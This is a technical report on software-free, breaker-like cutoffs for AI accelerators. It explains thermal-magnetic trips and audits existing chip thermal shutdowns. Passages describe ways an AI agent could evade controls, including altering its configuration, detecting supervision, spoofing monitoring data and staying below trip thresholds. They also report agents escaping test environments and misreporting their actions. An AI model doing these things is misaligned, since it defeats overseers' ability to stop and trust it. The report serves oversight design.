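# Passive Thermal Trips in Circuit Breakers as a Model for Software-Free Cutoffs on AI Accelerators

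## Why one might want a cutoff that no software controls

A circuit breaker opens an electrical circuit that is carrying too much current. Most household breakers contain a thermal trip, in which the current heats a strip of two bonded metals until the strip bends and releases a latch, without any software. Some engineers who doubt that software can restrain a capable AI system want AI chips to carry a safeguard that no code can change. A cutoff that worked like a thermal trip would be about the simplest such safeguard, because it would contain no code. Whether it would work depends on its purpose, and people who discuss shutting down AI often use the same words for two quite different purposes.

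### Accelerators, racks and clusters

An accelerator is a chip or module built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre accelerator that often appears in proposals for hardware controls, has 80 billion transistors, according to a survey of such proposals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Operators put several accelerators in a server, stack the servers in a rack (a steel cabinet with its own power feed) and connect the racks by fast links into a cluster, so that many accelerators can work on one job. Switching off AI hardware can therefore mean removing power from a chip, a rack or a whole building.

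A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them over weeks or months as examples pass through a cluster of accelerators. Each accelerator does part of the calculation and keeps exchanging results with the others. Ansari describes frontier runs as spanning hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and the largest clusters now hold more than a hundred thousand. The power draw is high and sustained. Even BLOOM, a 2022 language model that is small by present standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts.

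Running a finished model, called inference or serving, leaves its numbers unchanged and takes far less computing than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sites that could run a dangerous model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. A cutoff sized for a training cluster might never open if the same model is running in a few rented racks.

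### Software controls and how they fail

Most day-to-day limits on an AI job are programs. A job scheduler assigns work to machines and can cancel it. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks a program may reach. Monitoring programs check logs and model output and raise alarms, and a shutdown command stops the machines. Developers combine these controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how, at OpenAI, an AI monitor checks a model's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Salesforce sells a product that blocks the credentials an AI agent (a model that takes actions with tools) needs to continue.

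Software controls often share machines, networks and privileges with the thing they limit, so one fault can disable both. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can happen without malice. In June 2019, maintenance software at Google stopped programs that managed part of the company's network. The Next Web (2019) attributed the failure to two normally harmless settings and a bug. Google had configured the network-control jobs to stop during maintenance, and had made the software that ran them eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. The network ran normally for several minutes, then lost much of its capacity. According to Google Cloud's incident report, engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their tools failed because they were competing for the same congested network.

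In October 2021, Facebook went down after a command meant to assess spare capacity cut its data centres off from one another. A bug in the audit tool had let the command through. The rest of the internet could no longer look up Facebook's addresses, and that failure also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would normally have used, according to Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*.

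Nothing in either case was trying to defeat the controls, but a capable model might. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, observe that an AI agent runs in the same software stack as its constraints and may eventually subvert them, for instance by changing its own configuration or detecting when it is under supervision. Colgan and colleagues add that an agent could compromise the IT systems that carry a shutdown order, or supply false monitoring data so that nobody thinks to give one.

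Events in 2026 made this less hypothetical. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By September NVIDIA (2026) had described agents at several laboratories breaking out of their test environments, with some misreporting what they had done. NVIDIA has a commercial interest here because it sells a remedy, but OpenAI itself admitted the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that breach. Anthropic's published figures are less reassuring. Axios reports that in a test with 40 specially designed simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials, the monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer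 models have since overtaken.

One remedy is to keep the control in software but move it to a different machine. NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a separate networking processor placed on the server's only path to the model. It decrypts the agent's traffic and checks requests against policy rules, and the company says it can contain an agent within milliseconds. The press called Sentry a hardware "kill switch", but the text of *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) more carefully describes a safety net, and NVIDIA (2026) calls it "a security software framework". The separate hardware isolates Sentry from the agent, but software still decides whether to contain the agent.

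*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls an instrument as "a fallible operator". It warns that confining the agent's code does not replace safety interlocks, which are devices at the instrument that block operation in unsafe conditions.

A cutoff with no program goes further than separation, because it has no code to alter, no password to steal and no network connection to lose. But it cannot distinguish a permitted request from a forbidden one, as Sentry can, because a strip of metal responds only to heat.

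### Four kinds of cutoff

Trusted software is software that must behave correctly for a safety function to work. The table sorts cutoffs by what triggers them, which largely determines whether they need trusted software.

| Kind | What makes it act | Example | Trusted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive cutoff | The limited quantity itself supplies both the sensing and the action | Thermal circuit breaker in a house | None |
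| Hard-wired cutoff | An electronic sensor and fixed circuitry | Ground-fault socket of the classic design: a coil senses current leaking to earth and a fixed circuit opens the contacts | None |
| Firmware cutoff | A program stored in a controller on the chip, board or power supply | Induction hob whose controller stops the heating when a sensor reads too hot | The stored program |
| Commanded cutoff | An order from outside, or the absence of an expected permission | Emergency stop switch in a factory | Depends on what issues, carries and checks the order |

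Hard-wired and firmware cutoffs can look identical from outside, since both have a sensor, a chip and a switch, so a buyer has to ask whether the chip runs a program. Some newer ground-fault sockets contain a small processor that runs one.

Cutoffs that act on a command vary most in how much they depend on software. For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall (2026) interviewed Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who starts with the example of a factory where one big switch stops every machine. For AI, he suggests a keep-alive signal that must reach each data-centre chip every minute, or the chip stops working. A factory switch wired straight to a relay needs no software, but a computer must control whether the keep-alive signal continues, so the safety function depends on that computer's software even if the circuit in the chip cannot be changed.

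A safety device can be acceptable even if it relies on trusted software. Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when sensors show hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites these systems as the industrial precedent for shutting down AI. Many of them use programmable controllers, and their builders accept the software because they develop and test it to strict standards and keep it separate from the ordinary plant controls. So the case for a passive cutoff has to be that software of this quality is unavailable for AI clusters, or that even good software is doubtful against an AI adversary.

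### The call for a non-programmable safeguard

A group of computer architects at Princeton University, including Ma and Forzani, has made the second of those arguments. They want the hardware that runs AI to include a non-programmable safeguard that no software, including the operating system, can bypass or modify. They reason that hardware lies below anything a model can reach. This assumes that no attacker can alter the chip itself, which is more plausible when the attacker is a model than when it is a person with physical access and good tools.

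The call states a need but does not identify a physical quantity that could signal when a chip should stop, and the group's own designs get their trigger from elsewhere. Ma and Forzani propose a throttle on the chip's memory system and leave detection to others. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a switch that acts on an authenticated order from an external monitor.

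Nobody appears to have published a purely passive cutoff aimed at AI workloads. A limited search of preprints, websites and news in early December 2026 found none, though it could easily have missed a patent or an unpublished design inside a chipmaker. The 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey range from cloud billing records to export controls, and none breaks a circuit in response to a physical overload.

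The closest existing proposals are for cutoffs triggered by a command, or something close to that. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across a chip, each of which checks signed licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions deactivating a chip by blowing fuses. Unlike a household fuse, which is melted by the overload itself, these fuses blow only when another part of the system triggers them.

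A passive cutoff for AI workloads is only an idea, so it has no data sheet and no record of failures in service. Anyone assessing it has to reason from circuit breakers and the protective circuits that accelerators already have.

### Protecting equipment and stopping a dangerous computation

Equipment protection keeps chips, boards and cables from destroying themselves or starting a fire. Stopping a dangerous computation means ending a job because of what it does, such as breaking into other people's servers, even though the equipment may be working normally.

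A thermal breaker suits equipment protection because it responds to the heat that does the damage. Excess current produces heat, which destroys insulation and also bends the strip that opens the breaker. Nobody has shown that a dangerous computation has an equivalent physical effect. An accelerator being used to find a way into a hospital's network may run at the same power and temperature as one summarising reports. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. If an engineer lowers the threshold until the cutoff catches the dangerous job, it will also open on harmless ones, a problem electrical engineers call nuisance tripping.

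The two purposes also differ in what counts as success. A cutoff meant to protect an overheating accelerator succeeds even if the scheduler restarts the job on another machine, and the owner benefits from the restart. If the cutoff is meant to stop a dangerous computation, the same restart means it has failed. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He calls a global one almost impossible, which is consistent with Axios's objection that powerful systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. Even at a single site, cutting the grid connection may not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing theirs.

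An adversary that knows the threshold, whether a person or a model, could deliberately hold a job just below it, which an overloaded cable cannot do.

A passive cutoff might still serve the second purpose as a crude ceiling. Ma and Forzani argue that an AI system's capabilities depend partly on the hardware available to it, so a throttled system must either work more slowly or fall back on a weaker model. By the same logic, a device that capped the power of a whole site would limit what anyone could run there, whatever their intent. But it would limit only the size of jobs, and small jobs can also do harm.

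Protecting hardware is different from being able to control an AI product, and the difference matters when reading a vendor's claim or a proposed law. Hall reported in September 2026 that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in the US Congress. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Evidence that a thermal cutoff protects a circuit board has almost no bearing on whether a developer has that ability.

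### Questions for a specifier

Anyone specifying a software-free cutoff for accelerators, or checking a claim to have built one, should first determine which of the two purposes it serves. The remaining questions come in roughly this order, because each answer narrows the options for the next.

1. How does a thermal breaker manage without software, and which features of its design does that depend on?
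2. Which cutoffs do accelerators already have, and which of them rely on firmware?
3. What physical quantity should trigger the new cutoff?
4. At what level should it open, and after how long?
5. Where should it go, who could tamper with it, and how can anyone prove that it works?
6. If no physical signal separates dangerous jobs from harmless ones, who may send a command, and how will the cutoff authenticate it?
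7. When the cutoff opens, does the job end, or does it continue on other machines?

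## How a bimetallic element opens a circuit

Most parts of a thermal circuit breaker turn the small, slow bending of its two-metal strip into a fast break in the circuit.

### From overload to open contacts

Pushing a breaker's handle to switch it on brings two metal contacts together so that current can flow. It also charges a spring that would pull the contacts apart if a latch didn't hold it back. According to a maintenance guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the current flows from the supply through the contacts, then through the bimetal (the bonded strip), and out to whatever the circuit feeds.

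Current heats the strip because the strip has a slight electrical resistance. One of its two metals expands more than the other, and because they are bonded together, the strip bends towards the metal that expands less. At normal current, its free end stops short of a pivoted trip bar. In an overload, the end reaches the bar and turns it, the bar releases the latch, and the spring pushes the contacts apart. Current briefly continues to flow through the air as an arc, and the circuit is open only when the arc has gone out.

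Closing the breaker by hand stores energy in a spring, which may open the contacts years later. The bending strip only releases the latch that holds the spring. If the strip pulled the contacts apart by itself, they would separate slowly, and an arc would burn across the narrow gap and damage them. The spring opens them quickly even if the strip took an hour to bend. The latch and spring are therefore as important as the strip, because a latch stuck in hardened grease can keep the contacts closed however hot the strip becomes.

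Trip-free construction prevents anyone from defeating the breaker by holding its handle in the ON position. When the latch releases, the handle disengages from the contacts, and they part even if someone is still pushing. IEC 60898-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for household breakers, requires this construction. *Electrical Accessories* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of the 2002 edition, makes a small exception when someone closes a breaker onto an existing fault, allowing the contacts to touch for an instant before they spring open.

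Some breakers for emergency lighting and other essential circuits are not trip-free, because losing the circuit could be worse than overheating it. An operator trying to save an expensive training run might reason the same way, so an accelerator cutoff meant to resist its own operators should be trip-free. An ordinary breaker also stays open after a trip until a person resets it.

### How far the strip bends

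The deflection follows from the geometry of the strip. Stephen Timoshenko published the general analysis in 1925. For two layers of equal thickness and stiffness, with one end fixed and the whole strip at the same temperature, it reduces to

δ = 3 Δα ΔT L² / (4h)

Here δ is the sideways movement of the free end, Δα is the difference between the two metals' coefficients of expansion (the fraction by which each lengthens per degree), ΔT is the rise above the temperature at which the strip is straight, L is the strip's length and h is its total thickness. Doubling the length quadruples the movement, and doubling the thickness halves it.

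Suppose a strip 40 mm long, 6 mm wide and 1 mm thick pairs brass with Invar, a nickel-iron alloy that hardly expands. The difference in their expansion coefficients, Δα, is about 18 millionths per degree, so a rise of 100 °C moves the free end by about 2.2 mm. If the latch blocks part of that movement, the strip would press against it with roughly 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams, for each millimetre blocked, which is enough to turn a well-made trip bar.

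The distance to the trip bar therefore sets the temperature at which the breaker opens. Manufacturers typically adjust this distance with a small screw during calibration and then seal the screw. In the example, moving the bar by a tenth of a millimetre changes the temperature rise needed to trip the breaker by nearly 5 per cent, but changes the tripping current by only a little over 2 per cent, because heating depends on the square of the current.

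Weinmann explains in *What you need to know about miniature circuit breaker trip curves* that miniature breakers, the small kind found in homes, have fixed operating parameters, so a buyer who wants a different threshold has to choose a different breaker. Some larger thermal breakers have a dial that adjusts the thermal threshold. On certain models from ABB, an electrical equipment maker, the dial can lower it to as little as 70 per cent of the rated current.

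A breaker's calibration holds at only one surrounding temperature, because the strip bends according to its total temperature, whatever the source of the heat. IEC 60898-1 uses 30 °C as its reference, while EPRI gives 40 °C as the usual figure for the larger moulded-case breakers common in American industry. For example, a breaker whose strip releases the latch at 130 °C might need at least 1.2 times its rated current to trip in a 30 °C room. In a 60 °C enclosure, the current would have to heat the strip by only 70 degrees instead of 100, so the minimum would fall to almost exactly the rated current, and the breaker would be close to tripping needlessly whenever its circuit was fully loaded. At −5 °C, the minimum would rise to about 1.4 times the rated current.

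The standard allows a good deal of this drift. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires a breaker to carry its rated current at about 40 °C without opening. At about −5 °C, the breaker must open within the allowed time at 1.9 times its rated current, which is far higher than the limit at 30 °C.

Designers can cancel most of the drift with a second bimetal that carries no current. They mount it so that a warm room moves the trip bar away by as much as it moves the main strip forwards. Only the heat from the current then closes the gap. An uncompensated breaker can work better when it sits beside its cable in a hot cupboard, because the cable can safely carry less current there and the breaker trips at a lower current. If the cable runs somewhere cooler than the breaker, the same drift causes needless trips.

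### The magnetic element

A short circuit can drive hundreds of times the rated current through a breaker, and the bimetallic strip reacts too slowly to prevent damage. Most breakers therefore also contain an electromagnet that carries the same current as the strip. Its pull grows with the square of the current. Above a certain current, it pulls in a piece of iron that turns the same trip bar as the strip does, and the latch and spring then work as before. *Thermal-magnetic circuit breakers* (Repas, 2006) reports that such a breaker can put out the arc in as little as 4 milliseconds.

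The magnetic element's trip level has to be high enough that the breaker stays closed during the brief surge many machines draw when they start. According to EPRI, motors start at between 6 and more than 13 times their running current. IEC 60898-1 therefore defines three types of breaker. The magnetic element of a type B breaker acts between 3 and 5 times the rated current, type C between 5 and 10 times, and type D between 10 and 20 times. A breaker must take at least a tenth of a second to open at the bottom of its range and less than that at the top. Weinmann also describes a more sensitive type Z, which acts at 2 to 3 times the rated current and suits semiconductor devices.

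The magnetic element is as passive as the bimetallic strip. A passive device can also produce a delay without heat. EPRI describes breakers in which a magnetic coil draws an iron core through a damping fluid, and the fluid supplies the delay.

### Putting out the arc

As the contacts separate, the air between them ionises and carries the current as an arc. The arc's magnetic field drives it into the arc chute, a stack of closely spaced steel plates that splits it into shorter arcs and cools them.

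Alternating current makes the arc between the contacts fairly easy to extinguish. Mains current passes through zero 100 or 120 times a second, depending on the country. The arc goes out at each zero and stays out if the gap has cooled enough to withstand the returning voltage.

Direct current never passes through zero, so the breaker has to force it there. The rate at which current i changes in a simple DC circuit follows

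L꜀ di/dt = V − Ri − Vₐ

where L꜀ is the circuit's inductance (its tendency to keep current flowing), V is the supply voltage, R is the resistance and Vₐ is the voltage across the arc. The current can fall all the way to zero only if Vₐ exceeds V. The breaker must therefore stretch and divide the arc until it needs more voltage than the supply can provide, while absorbing energy from both the supply and the circuit's magnetic field. A short arc between two plates takes something like 20 to 30 volts, so an 800-volt supply calls for a few tens of gaps in series.

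A given breaker can interrupt less current on DC than on AC. EPRI gives the example of a breaker that can stop 65,000 amperes at 480 volts AC but perhaps only 10,000 amperes at 250 volts DC. Installers often wire several poles (separate current paths, each with its own contacts) in series to share the voltage.

AI hardware runs on direct current, and the voltages are rising. NVIDIA plans to bring 800 volts DC to its racks, but EPRI's list of typical DC ratings for moulded-case breakers stops at 600 volts. In *800 VDC Architecture*, NVIDIA's 2026 white paper on the change, Huntington and Tu consider protecting 125-ampere branches with either moulded-case breakers or solid-state breakers, which interrupt current with semiconductors. They think the moulded-case type may be the most practical at first because it is widely available, but it can take up to about 20 milliseconds to clear a fault.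 A household breaker would be unsuitable because IEC 60898-1 covers only alternating current up to 440 volts. For DC, BSI's *Electrical accessories circuit breakers for overcurrent protection for household and similar installations* refers readers to a separate part of the standard.

The bimetallic strip works equally well on AC and DC. Alternating current is normally measured by its heating effect, so 100 amperes of either heats the strip by the same amount. EPRI estimates that the magnetic element typically needs 10 to 40 per cent more current to trip on DC than on AC. Electronic trip units that sense current through a transformer cannot measure steady DC.

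### Why a large overload opens the breaker sooner

A thermal breaker takes minutes to open on a small overload and seconds on a large one. Engineers call this inverse-time behaviour and plot it as a trip curve, a graph of opening time against multiples of the rated current. A simple model reproduces the curve's shape.

Treat the strip as a single body with one temperature. Current I flowing through resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R. The strip loses heat at the rate kθ, where θ is its temperature above the surroundings and k measures how easily heat escapes. The difference warms the strip:

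C dθ/dt = I²R − kθ

C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the strip by one degree. If the strip starts cold and the current is constant, the solution is

θ(t) = (I²R/k)(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ = C/k

The time constant τ is the time the strip takes to get 63 per cent of the way to its final temperature. That final temperature rise is I²R/k, and if it falls short of the rise that releases the latch, the breaker never opens. The smallest current that ever trips the device is the one whose final temperature just reaches the release point. Let r be the actual current divided by this minimum. The strip then reaches the release point when

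r²(1 − e^(−t/τ)) = 1

and solving for the time gives

t = τ ln[r²/(r² − 1)]

If r is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite trip time and the breaker stays closed. If r is just above 1, the breaker trips slowly. With a time constant of 120 seconds, a current 1 per cent over the minimum takes nearly eight minutes to trip it. Under large overloads, the strip loses little heat before the breaker trips, and the trip time approaches τ/r², so doubling the current cuts the time to about a quarter.

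With illustrative values of τ = 120 seconds and a minimum tripping current of 1.2 times the rating, a current of 1.45 times the rating gives r = 1.45/1.2 = 1.208 and r² = 1.460. The trip time is then 120 × ln(1.460/0.460), or about 139 seconds.

The limits at 1.13, 1.45 and 2.55 times the rated current come from the 2002 text of IEC 60898-1. IEC (2015) mainly revised that text's treatment of terminals, a hot-wire fire test and the short-circuit diagrams. Schneider Electric's *Characteristics of the inverse time-delay over-current opening releases at the reference temperature* gives the same limits at 1.13 and 1.45.

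The American standard is UL 489, *Molded-Case Circuit Breakers, Molded-Case Switches and Circuit-Breaker Enclosures* (14th edition, 2025). The table below gives its limits as summarised in a Schneider manual, *Compact NSF and NSJ 150 to 600 A Circuit Breakers* (ManualsOnline). The last row is a field-test limit from NEMA, the American manufacturers' association, which TestGuy reproduces in *Instantaneous Trip Tolerances for Field Testing of Circuit Breakers*.

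| Multiple of rated current | Model, from cold | Published limit | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Never opens | No limit at exactly this current | – |
| 1.13 | Never opens | Must stay closed for 1 hour (up to 63 A) | Bureau of Indian Standards |
| 1.35 | 187 s | Must open within 2 hours (above 50 A) | ManualsOnline |
| 1.45 | 139 s | Must open within 1 hour (up to 63 A) | Bureau of Indian Standards |
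| 2 | 54 s | Must open within 3 minutes (30 A) | ManualsOnline |
| 2.55 | 30 s | Must open in 1 to 60 seconds (up to 32 A) | Bureau of Indian Standards |
| 3 | 21 s | Should open within 50 seconds (up to 30 A and 250 V) | TestGuy |

The model satisfies every limit, but the limits are so loose that many other models would too. A breaker that never opens below 1.4 times its rated current could also comply with IEC 60898-1, and it would carry a 35 per cent overload indefinitely.

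The IEC test at 1.45 times the rating starts with a warm breaker. The tester runs the breaker at 1.13 times its rating for an hour, then raises the current within five seconds. For a strip already warmed by a steady current, the formula becomes t = τ ln[(r² − p²)/(r² − 1)], where p is the earlier current divided by the minimum tripping current. Because of the earlier load, the model's breaker opens in about 26 seconds instead of the 139 it takes from cold.

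The model's predictions only partly match figures for actual breakers. At five times the rated current, it predicts that a breaker will open in 7 seconds. That is within the 6 to 30 seconds EPRI gives for an example 30-ampere breaker, but longer than the 0.45 to 6 seconds listed for a 20-ampere miniature breaker in a catalogue on Electrika. For a warm breaker at one and a half times its setting, ABB gives 36.8 seconds, while the model predicts 52 seconds if the breaker had been running at exactly its setting. The model is good enough to explain the shape of a trip curve, but not to set a threshold without measurements.

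The thermal formula leaves out several effects. Heat spreads from the strip into the case, terminals and cables, which warm at different rates, so a real breaker has several time constants. EPRI advises testers to attach at least four feet of cable of the correct size, because a shorter or thinner cable carries away less heat and the breaker may open too soon. Neighbouring breakers also add heat. The strip's resistance changes as it warms, its temperature is uneven during a rapid overload, and friction in the latch varies from one breaker to the next. The formula no longer predicts the opening time once the current is high enough for the magnetic element to act.

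The fivefold range in EPRI's example is normal for thermal trips. Manufacturers draw a trip curve as a broad band to allow for variation between breakers of the same type. They establish the curve with their own tests, and UL certification does not directly verify all of it.

### What an accelerator cutoff could borrow

Like any passive cutoff, a thermal-magnetic breaker has no code or network connection to attack. No external signal can open it unless someone adds an accessory such as a shunt trip, which responds to an electrical signal, or an undervoltage release, which responds to the loss of one. The dimensions and position of its metal parts set its threshold, so changing the threshold requires physical access to the breaker. It also needs no separate power supply, because the overload provides the heat that bends the strip and the spring already stores the energy to part the contacts.

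Not every circuit breaker works this way. ABB's electronic trip units use a microprocessor to decide when to open the breaker, and its Emax range, which covers 400 to 5,000 amperes, comes only with electronic units. One unit for its smaller breakers can also join a communication network. These units count as firmware cutoffs in this report, and the large breakers that feed a data hall may well use them. EPRI rates electronic units as more accurate and repeatable than thermal-magnetic ones, which gives buyers good reason to choose them. A specifier who wants a passive cutoff has to ask for a thermal-magnetic trip by name and check what accessories come with it.

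Even a true thermal trip has limits that would matter for accelerators, because the strip's only record of past overloads is its temperature, and that record fades as the strip cools. In the model, a load can draw twice the rated current for 20 seconds, then nothing for 100 seconds, and repeat this cycle forever without tripping the breaker, because the strip never exceeds about two-thirds of the temperature rise needed to release the latch. This is usually the right result for a cable, which also cools between overloads. But a cutoff meant to limit how much computing someone does over a week would need the information that is lost when the strip cools.

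A computation can also affect the strip only through the current it draws or the heat it releases nearby.

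## Finding out which existing accelerator cutoffs depend on firmware

Accelerators already have several cutoffs that respond to heat or current. The on-chip ones all use electronic sensors, so each is either a hard-wired or a firmware cutoff. A phrase such as "hardware protection" in a data sheet can describe either kind.

### Five questions for any cutoff

An auditor can sort them out by asking the same five questions of each:

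1. What senses the dangerous condition?
2. What decides that it has passed the limit?
3. What acts to stop the current or the computation?
4. Who can change the threshold?
5. Who can reset the cutoff after it has acted?

A household breaker's thermal trip is entirely mechanical. A bimetal strip senses heat, the gap between the strip and the trip bar sets the threshold, and a spring opens the contacts. Only a person at the breaker can change the threshold or reset the breaker.

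An electronic cutoff is easiest to trace backwards, from the part that physically interrupts the power or halts the chip, along the wire that controls it, to the sensor. The trace should identify every component on that path that runs a program, and who can write to those components and to any register (a small memory cell inside a chip) that holds the threshold. The cutoff depends on trusted software if a faulty or hostile program anywhere on the path could stop it from acting.

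The answer about the threshold needs the most careful checking, because a program may set the threshold even if the comparison circuit contains no code. If the documents don't cover a question, the accurate entry is "not documented", followed by a letter to the manufacturer.

### On the chip

Graphcore's *Thermal protection* gives unusually direct answers for the C600, a plug-in accelerator card from a British chipmaker. As the chip heats up, the card goes through four steps:

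| Chip temperature | What happens | What carries it out | Recovers at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 °C | Power capped at 132 watts | Firmware | 76 °C |
| 85 °C | Clock slowed to 200 MHz | Firmware | 80 °C |
| 92 °C | Power removed from the chip | Firmware | No recovery temperature |
| 97 °C | Chip forced into reset | Direct hardware control | No recovery temperature |

The power cap and the slower clock let a job continue during a period of poor airflow. At 92 °C the job is lost, and Graphcore expects the card to get that hot only if something on it has failed. The hardware reset acts if the firmware has not removed the power by then, or if the temperature is rising too fast for the firmware to respond.

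This is a sensible arrangement for protecting equipment, because the firmware can respond gently and the hardware acts if the firmware fails. If an attacker rewrote the controller's firmware, only the reset at 97 °C would remain. That reset would still protect the chip from heat damage, but it wouldn't stop the attacker's job, which could run indefinitely on a well-cooled card.

The reset is also a weaker action than the step below it. It ends the computation by holding the chip's circuits in their starting state, but it leaves the power supply connected, so it might not stop heat that comes from a damaged power circuit. The documentation doesn't specify where the 97 °C figure is stored, so the audit's fourth question remains unanswered.

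Network equipment in AI clusters follows a similar pattern, and losing it can interrupt a job just as losing an accelerator can. Firmware shuts down the ConnectX-5 network card at 115 °C, and NVIDIA states that the card shuts itself down at 130 °C if the firmware fails. In the manual for the newer ConnectX-8, NVIDIA again gives 115 °C for the firmware and mentions an automatic shutdown mechanism, but lists no separate temperature for a firmware failure. An auditor therefore can't tell from the manual whether an independent backstop exists. According to NVIDIA (2023), the management system in one of its switches shuts the switch down at 105 °C.

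The manual for Skyway, NVIDIA's gateway between two types of network, is clearer about who can change the shutdown temperature. An administrator can set the firmware's threshold anywhere from 50 to 110 °C in the start-up settings. The processor's own thermal trip sets the emergency limit, and NVIDIA says no software interface can change it.

*Power and Thermal Management*, a chapter of Intel's manual for software developers, describes this kind of trip in a "catastrophic shutdown detector" that Intel introduced with its P6 processor family, which dates from the 1990s. The detector is always enabled. When the core reaches a factory-set temperature, the processor halts until the next reset. Another edition of the chapter adds that this mechanism is not visible to software, although the processor's other three thermal mechanisms are.

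The idea is still in use. In a data sheet from May, Intel (2026) describes an internal sensor that stops all execution at about 125 °C, far enough above normal operating temperatures to avoid false trips. The processor then signals the rest of the system through a pin called THERMTRIP#. These are central processors, so they show that chipmakers can build such a cutoff and have done so for decades, but not that any given accelerator has one. Even Intel's version differs from a breaker on the fifth question, because a remote command can often reset a server without anyone walking up to it.

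### Between the module and the baseboard

Many accelerators come as flat modules that plug into a baseboard, a circuit board that powers and links several of them. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, defines the connections for one widely used type in its *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5*. Contributors included Google, Meta and Intel.

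This specification requires the module to have a THERMTRIP# output. The # means that the signal is active when the line is low. A resistor normally holds the line at 3.3 volts, and the module pulls it low when any of its components suffers a catastrophic thermal event. Logic on the module then latches the signal, so it stays low even after the module has cooled. The signal resets only when the baseboard removes and restores the module's input voltages.

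In response, the module is supposed to shut down all its own power rails, the separate supply voltages its components use. The baseboard should turn off the clocks it sends to the module, electrically disconnect its signal lines and cut every input rail. Disconnecting the lines keeps current from leaking into the unpowered module through its signal pins.

The specification identifies the parts that carry out the cutoff, but not whether they depend on firmware. "Module logic" could be a few fixed gates or a microcontroller running a program. On the other side of the line, a simple circuit could cut the power when the line drops, or the line could run to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that operators use to manage the server remotely. All of these designs would comply with the specification, so a buyer who wants a hard-wired cutoff has to see the schematics for both sides.

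The latch resembles the one in a breaker because cooling alone doesn't restore power. But a person has to reset a breaker, while a management controller may be able to power-cycle the module seconds after the trip, on command from a remote operator or a script. A compromised controller could do so repeatedly.

The Open Compute Project also asks for temperature sensors accurate to within 3 °C. Two such sensors could disagree by 6 °C, which is more than the gap between the C600's last two steps, so if those steps used separate sensors, the hardware might act before the firmware. The C600 lists the same on-chip sensor for all four steps, which avoids this problem, but a sensor reading 20 °C too low would delay all four.

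PWRBRK#, short for "power brake", sends a signal in the other direction: the baseboard pulls the line low to make the module reduce its power in an emergency. The specification gives the example of a drop in supply voltage. A module that normally needs at least 44 volts should keep working at lower power between 40 and 44 volts, and the baseboard can use PWRBRK# to keep its power down. An optional pair of lines called PWRRDT# offers three levels of power reduction, with the details left to each product.

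None of these lines turns the module off, so PWRBRK# is a throttle. How far it relies on software depends on what drives it. A circuit that monitors the supply voltage needs no software, while a management controller that adds up the rack's power does. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, the later draft for modules of up to 1,000 watts, keeps both signals and requires the same response from the baseboard after a thermal trip.

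### A hardware shutdown that a setting turns off

NVIDIA's Orin and Thor chips, which run its DRIVE OS operating system for vehicle computers, have a shutdown path that appears to be hard-wired. NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown* says that one reading combines all the chip's internal temperature sensors, and an external sensor provides a redundant check. If the temperature exceeds the limit, a signal goes to a separate power-management chip, which triggers an immediate shutdown.

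The standard configuration prevents this automatic shutdown by setting the property `disable_thermtrip_reset` to 1, and the system only notifies a safety manager. To restore the shutdown, an engineer deletes the property from a configuration file and rebuilds the data that the chip's power-management processor reads.

NVIDIA gives no reason on that page. A plausible one is that a driving computer that suddenly shuts down is more dangerous than one that overheats, which would be the same trade-off as in breakers that are not trip-free. If so, the default is reasonable for a car, but one line of configuration still disables the hardware cutoff.

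This does not imply that NVIDIA's data-centre products ship in the same state. But an auditor needs more than a diagram showing a sensor wired to a power chip. The manufacturer should also list every setting that can mask, delay or reroute the signal, and state who can install a new configuration. Many systems accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, which keeps most attackers out, but the auditor must then also trust the signing process and the code that checks signatures.

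### Hardware slowdown on data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs report why they are running below full speed, and they list hardware and software slowdowns separately. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* defines a hardware slowdown as one that cuts the core clock by a factor of two or more. It can result from excessive temperature, excessive power draw, or an external power brake, which the system's power supply might trigger. The software mechanisms reduce the clocks more gently, to keep the GPU and its memory within their maximum operating temperatures or to keep power under a set cap.

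A GPU running at half its clock speed is still computing, so a job limited by arithmetic would take about twice as long and then finish. The "HW" in the name distinguishes the mechanism from the software slowdowns, but NVIDIA's definition does not rule out a program on the GPU itself being involved in triggering the slowdown.

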